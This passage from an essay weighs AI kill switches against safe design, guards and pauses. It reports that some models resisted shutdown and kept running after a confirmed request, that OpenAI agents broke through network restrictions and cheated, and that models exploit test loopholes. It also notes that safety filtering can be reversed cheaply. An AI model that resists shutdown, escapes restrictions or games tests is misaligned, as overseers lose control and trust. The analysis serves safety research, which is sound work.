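If the assistant always asks, a human with version 1.0 should refuse, because agreeing is worth −1 on average, and a human with version 2.0 should agree, because agreeing is worth 2 on average. Over all four combinations, the plan is worth (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.

The assistant can do better by running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code. When asked, the human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, so the plan is worth (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. The assistant acts without asking only when the code is legacy, where the worst possible result is a mild loss of 1.

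One remedy would be for the assistant to tell the human which code it has. The human could then approve only the two good combinations, for an average of (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2, and the assistant would have no reason to act alone. But a partial remedy can make the assistant defer less often. Garber and colleagues found games in which this happens when the human gets better information or the assistant can send a few more messages.

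Garber and colleagues argue that a plan can be undesirable even if it maximises the human's payoff in the game, because the payoff may not include everything the human cares about. They leave open how often such games arise in practice. The imbalance in knowledge is realistic, though. In July, OpenAI's agents had exchanged tens of thousands of messages before the company knew of the break-in.

### How likely resistance is

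These models show when an agent would have a reason to resist being stopped, but they don't show how often real agents will resist. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the case for expecting dangerous resistance needs much stronger assumptions than its supporters have defended. Staying switched on helps with many goals, but an agent may also have goals that conflict with staying on, such as respecting human preferences. An agent that receives an urgent request to shut down also learns that people think something terrible may happen if it continues. Thorstad compares this with a dog that would like to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

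This is a good reply to the claim that almost any capable agent would resist being switched off. But it relies on much the same conditions as the off-switch game, because the agent has to care what people want and treat the request as evidence. Thorstad thinks agents may well meet these conditions and Thornley thinks it could be hard to ensure that they do, but neither suggests that a better button would settle the matter.

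Recent evidence gives some support to both. Current models usually stop when told to, but *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that none complied in every scenario and that some carried on even after confirming the request was genuine.

### What the switch depends on

In the off-switch game, the switch works because of how the robot is designed. Its uncertainty, its concern for the human's interests and its way of learning from the human are features of the machine, so they would count as inherently safe design, the first step of the three-step method. A developer who uses the switch to justify putting less effort into that design also makes the switch less effective.

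A developer could instead put the switch out of the agent's reach, for example by giving it no access to the computers that control its power. The switch would then work whatever the agent's goals were, as MuZero's does. But that barrier acts as a guard, and machinery law ranks guards, like safer design, above the emergency stop. Soares and colleagues do not think such a barrier is enough for very capable systems, which might get past limits their makers thought were secure. They consider it "unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", and would instead remove the incentive to resist.

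Carey makes the best case for the button itself. A shutdown button is there for when every other assurance has failed, so it should not depend on the rest of the system being free of errors. Carey concludes that the theorems about machines that defer to humans are "no substitute for a working shutdown button" and proposes a small, simple module, ideally with rigorously verified code, that can override everything else. Robot standards require similar independence of a hard mechanical stop. Carey's argument strongly supports having a backup, even when the machine is designed to cooperate.

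Carey's module still depends on the design of the rest of the system, which must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module and some small incentive to keep it, even when much else in the system is wrong. Ordinary testing might not reveal whether a developer has achieved this. In Carey's example, nine machines out of ten have no sign error and would obey the button in a test, but the button is needed for the one that has the error.

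## Applying the three-step method to frontier AI

Engineers in other safety-critical industries also put safe design first. ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, set out the same order of steps in Guide 51, their advice to people who write safety standards for any kind of product. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) try to apply this order to frontier AI in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Like machine designers, they argue that safe design should come first because measures built into a product are the most likely to keep working.

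Varshney (2016) had already applied engineers' safety principles to machine learning, using the four groups from Möller and Hansson (2008): inherently safe design, safety reserves (such as a rope much stronger than its load requires), safe failure and procedural safeguards. He suggested models simple enough for people to inspect as a form of safe design, and programs that pass uncertain cases to a person as a form of safe failure. Neither idea is easy to apply to a frontier model, which is far too large to inspect in that way and may take thousands of actions in a row.

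Ziosi and colleagues sort AI safety measures by where they act, starting with the training data and working outwards. The table gives their main doubts about each level and adds the closest step in machine safety.

| Level | Example | Main doubt | Closest step in machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Removing dangerous material before training | Filters make mistakes, and seem to work better on scientific knowledge than on tendencies such as toxicity | Inherently safe design |
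| Model | Training a model to refuse requests, or to "unlearn" a dangerous skill | Users can often bypass or reverse the training | Inherently safe design, if it lasts |
| System | Monitors, filters and controls around the model | Monitors go out of date, and filters may block too little or too much | Safeguarding, including complementary measures |
| Ecosystem | Documentation and incident reports | These inform people but do not reduce risk directly | Information for users |

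The three-step method fits frontier AI only loosely, especially at the system level. That level includes both barriers that work by themselves and alerts that depend on someone responding, and machinery law ranks the two differently.

Ziosi and colleagues also raise a more basic doubt. The order is useful only if a designer can roughly predict which measures will work, and filtering data controls some kinds of behaviour much better than others. A developer who filtered the data but neglected the barriers around the model, because filtering ranks higher, could end up with a less safe system.

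### Removing dangerous knowledge

A language model learns from a large collection of text, so before training starts, a developer can remove material on topics such as making viruses more infectious. This is a first-step measure, like choosing a hydraulic fluid that does not burn.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the idea on models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from their list of terms associated with biological threats. This removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training. The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of knowledge related to biological weapons, and their general knowledge did not suffer.

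The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models (training them further) on the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this, on about 305 million tokens (words or parts of words). Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

Filtering also seems to work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual medical tokens from the training data. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents removed instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The trend is encouraging, but it may not continue in frontier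 models, which are far larger.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, however, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone with suitable data could reverse the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 of computing. In their own experiments, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences, and restoring the lost ability cost at most about $80.

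O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the bigger obstacle. The research dataset they used for the attack and its related tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Newer methods may also raise the computing cost. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) suppressed medical knowledge during training as well as filtering it out. Restoring that knowledge in a 1-billion-parameter model then took more than 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. But even if the same factor applied to the $100 estimate, the cost would be only about $2,000.

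These costs matter most when a developer publishes a model's weights, since anyone can then retrain it. A company that keeps the weights private controls who can retrain the model, but the model can still be given dangerous information from outside. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer dangerous questions when given a passage containing the answer, and an agent with a search tool can find such passages itself. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text.

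Filtering probably does less to change how a model behaves than what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training text, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to help with harmful requests. The cheating by OpenAI's agents in July looks more like a tendency. Filtering out hacking knowledge might have made them less able to break in, but much of that knowledge is also useful for ordinary programming.

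### An AI that does not act

The trouble in July came from agents pursuing a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI without goals of that kind, called Scientist AI. One part of it would generate theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. For example, a researcher could ask how likely a new drug is to damage the liver, and the system would estimate the risk without trying to bring about any result.

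Even a system that only answers questions can affect the world. For example, a published election forecast may change how people vote. Bengio and colleagues would reduce this influence by asking the system to predict what would happen if it did not exist. They would also keep its training objective independent of its effects on the real world, so that training never rewards it for changing anything.

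If Scientist AI worked, it would be a strong form of inherently safe design, comparable to removing a machine's moving parts. But it is a research plan, supported by arguments about how such a system would behave rather than by tests of a finished one. People would also have to do work they now give to agents, so it would be hard to persuade them to replace agents with it.

Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest a second use, as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm and block it if that probability was too high. This moves the proposal from the first step to the second, because the agent remains as hazardous as before and safety depends on the accuracy of the estimate. The guardrail would still rank above a kill switch, because it would act before the harm occurred and would not need a person to notice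 a problem.

### Limits on access, tools and permissions

A developer can also keep an agent away from whatever it might damage. An agent that books meeting rooms needs the office calendar but not the payroll system. If it cannot log in to payroll, it cannot change anyone's salary, even if a user tricks it, its training has gone wrong or it makes a mistake.

Such a limit is more like a fence than a filter that judges whether each request is dangerous. Filters can misjudge, and Rathi and Radford point out that even the ones companies run around their private models fail against attacks that take little effort to find. Withholding a password works without recognising an attack, but only if the agent has no other way in, and in July OpenAI's agents found gaps in their network restrictions. Hugging Face could not stop the agents either, but it could cancel their access, which was enough to lock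 them out.

Restricting permissions also becomes less useful as people give agents more to do. An agent that runs a company's computers needs wide access to them, much as a technician sometimes has to work on a machine with the guard open. The developer can still grant access for one task at a time, or require approval for irreversible actions.

The kill switch comes after these limits, as a complementary protective measure. It lets people stop an agent that has found a gap in the barrier or done something no one thought to forbid.

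### If nobody knows how to make the model safe

An engineer can measure the gap between two parts of a press and make it too narrow for a hand, but no developer can do anything comparable with a frontier model. According to Bengio and colleagues, nobody yet knows how to choose an AI agent's goals so as to rule out unwanted behaviour. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, writes that building safety constraints into systems that learn is notoriously hard, and argues that people should expect AI models to fail and should look closely at the fail-safe features around them.

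A developer may not know whether an attempt at safe design has worked. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that safety testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

This is a serious objection to applying the machinery order, because telling a developer to exhaust the design measures first gives little guidance if none of them is reliable. The developer could declare the first step finished almost immediately because nothing works well enough, or never finish it because there is always another experiment to try.

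An emergency stop also prevents more harm when the earlier steps are weak. In the invented example of the robot cell, fences and light curtains prevented 990 of 1,000 injuries, and a button prevented half of the remaining ten. If the safeguards around an AI system prevent only 500 of 1,000 harmful events, and a kill switch still prevents half of the rest, the switch prevents 250 harmful events, 50 times the five injuries that the button prevented.

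### Smaller hazards, stronger guards or no deployment

In the same figures, the kill switch prevents more harm without safe design because more harmful events reach it, but it still fails to stop half of them, so 250 get through instead of five. People are no quicker to notice a problem when safe design is absent. The switch may even be less reliable, since a model whose goals nobody could set properly may also have a reason to resist shutdown.

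A developer who cannot make a model safe can usually make it less dangerous. Bengio and colleagues list several ways to do this: limiting the model's knowledge to one field, allowing it fewer kinds of action, or letting it plan only a short way ahead. None of these requires solving the problem of how to set the model's goals.

Dobbe's discussion of a fatal 2016 crash in Florida illustrates the approach. A Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the highway, and the NTSB found that the car's control system could not identify crossing traffic of this kind. Dobbe suggests either making such scenarios detectable or restricting the system to situations where its errors cannot create a hazard. The manufacturer could restrict the system, for instance to roads without crossings, before anyone knew how to make it detect such traffic.

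If reducing hazards and strengthening guards still leaves too much risk, the developer can decide not to deploy the model. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as part of normal risk management. A developer should reassess the risk after each new measure and, if it is still unacceptable, add further measures, halt deployment or recall the model. Developers can therefore still apply the three-step method when safe design is unavailable, though they may not welcome the result.

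These replies are good but incomplete. Machinery law does not always require a manufacturer to abandon a machine that falls short, because general principle 3 of Annex III recognises that the state of the art may put some safety objectives out of reach. An AI developer could claim the same allowance after adopting every known measure. Narrowing a frontier model also removes some of what customers want from it. A model limited to chemistry may be safer, but it is no longer general-purpose, and nobody expects a manufacturer to make a press safer by removing its basic function.

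When the safeguards and the switch each stop half of the harmful events that reach them, raising either to 60 per cent prevents another 50 events. In the robot cell, the same improvement to the button would prevent only one more injury. A company with weak safeguards may therefore be right to spend much more on its kill switch than a machine builder spends on a button. This assumes that the two fail independently, which is doubtful if the same skills help a model get past both.

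Under the allowance for the state of the art, someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues note that in US aviation the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI developers mostly set their own criteria, and usually consider each risk separately without saying how much risk is acceptable overall. Even if a developer is right that nothing safer is possible, the model may not be safe enough to release.

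On balance, the objection justifies investing more in kill switches than the machinery comparison first suggests, but not using them as a substitute for reducing hazards or strengthening guards. Both of those measures reduce the number of events that people have to catch in time.

### Two meanings of "off switch"

Halting a running AI system is an emergency stop, while deciding not to build or release a dangerous one belongs to the first step, because it removes the hazard beforehand. People call both an "off switch", so a supporter of one can appear to support the other.

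The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a US nonprofit that considers human extinction a likely result of current AI development. Its *Summary* (2026) describes an off switch as the technical, legal and institutional means of shutting down both unsafe AI systems and AI projects. Governments could then impose a "halt", a long-term ban on frontier development, and enforce it through measures such as monitoring and restricting advanced computer chips. According to openparliament.ca, MIRI's Malo Bourgon told Canadian MPs that an off switch would give governments the option of restricting the most powerful general systems, and that building one does not mean shutting down all AI development.

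Where such an off switch ranks in the three-step method depends on when governments use it, since building it does not by itself remove any hazard. If they halt development before anyone has built a dangerous system, they eliminate the hazard. If they wait for a disaster to persuade them, they are reacting to danger, like a worker pressing an emergency stop, and would probably take far longer than the worker to decide what to do. MIRI recognises that they may get no such warning.

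In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) set out a treaty for this purpose. It would ban research that advances towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and set up checks that countries complied. They admit that the political will does not yet exist, and that new ways of developing AI could make the treaty less effective.

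Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of frontier development in general.

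Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes two of the details. The government could block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company also could not use a much more capable new model to improve its future models.

Blocking the training belongs to the first step, because the dangerous model never exists. Blocking only the release protects the public from ordinary use of the model, but the company may still run it internally, as OpenAI was doing with its research model in July. The waiting period is harder to classify. Temporarily restricting what a new model may do is a kind of safe design, but a three-month delay doesn't reduce the hazard unless developers use the time to do so.

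Anthropic has taken two voluntary steps of this kind, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It will try a 14-day waiting period, and it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment work. Lifland's modelling gives an idea of how much time such measures would gain:

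| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research |
| One six-week delay to training, while other research continues | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |

These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and Lifland thinks the last one is slightly too low. They also measure only time, and six weeks spent protecting a model's weights could be worthwhile even if the work barely delayed anything.

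Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. They disagree largely about how far away safe design is. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the US lead over China. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

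Competition also weakens the comparison with machinery. A factory can protect its workers from a dangerous press by not installing one, whatever other factories do, but an AI company that decides not to build a dangerous model does not protect the public from a competitor's. Eliminating the hazard may therefore require an agreement between companies or governments. A kill switch has the practical advantage that a single company can install it on its own systems, although it would not protect the public from a competitor's model either.

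### Copies, slow harms and dependent users

Unlike a factory press, an AI model can be copied by anyone who has its weights. O'Brien and colleagues quote the first *International AI Safety Report*, from 2025, which states that once weights are available for public download, nobody can withdraw all the copies. The developer can switch off only the copies on its own servers. Filters and monitors don't help either, because whoever runs a copy can remove them.

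When a company publishes a model's weights, copies keep only the safety measures built into the model. Publication therefore makes the first step, safer design, more important and the kill switch almost irrelevant. However, people can reverse even data filtering, one of the most durable of those measures, with few resources. Theft has the same effect as publication, so a company that protects its weights also protects its ability to stop the model.

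Some harms develop too slowly for anyone to see an emergency. Ziosi and colleagues describe a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of separate conversations in which ChatGPT gave harmful advice. They also point to gradual effects on education, mental health and people's judgement, which developers may miss because they often test models on short exchanges. A kill switch can prevent only further harm once such a pattern is clear.

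This limits the comparison with a sudden accident but fits the ranking well. A noisy press damages hearing over many years, and its stop button doesn't protect workers because there is never a particular moment to press it. The manufacturer has to make the press quieter. The equivalent for an AI model would be to change how it responds over long periods of use and monitor for effects that no single conversation reveals.

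Shutting down an AI system may also harm the people who rely on it. If a hospital uses a model to schedule operations, stopping the model without a replacement could delay treatment. The graduated measures in the US bill, such as moving work to an earlier version, could limit that harm, but only if the hospital has kept the earlier version or another backup ready.

The more people depend on a model, the more reason its operator has to hesitate before stopping it. Not releasing a new model avoids this problem because nobody relies on it yet. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that applies the same distinction on a larger scale, stopping dangerous advances in AI while letting people keep the safe applications they already have.
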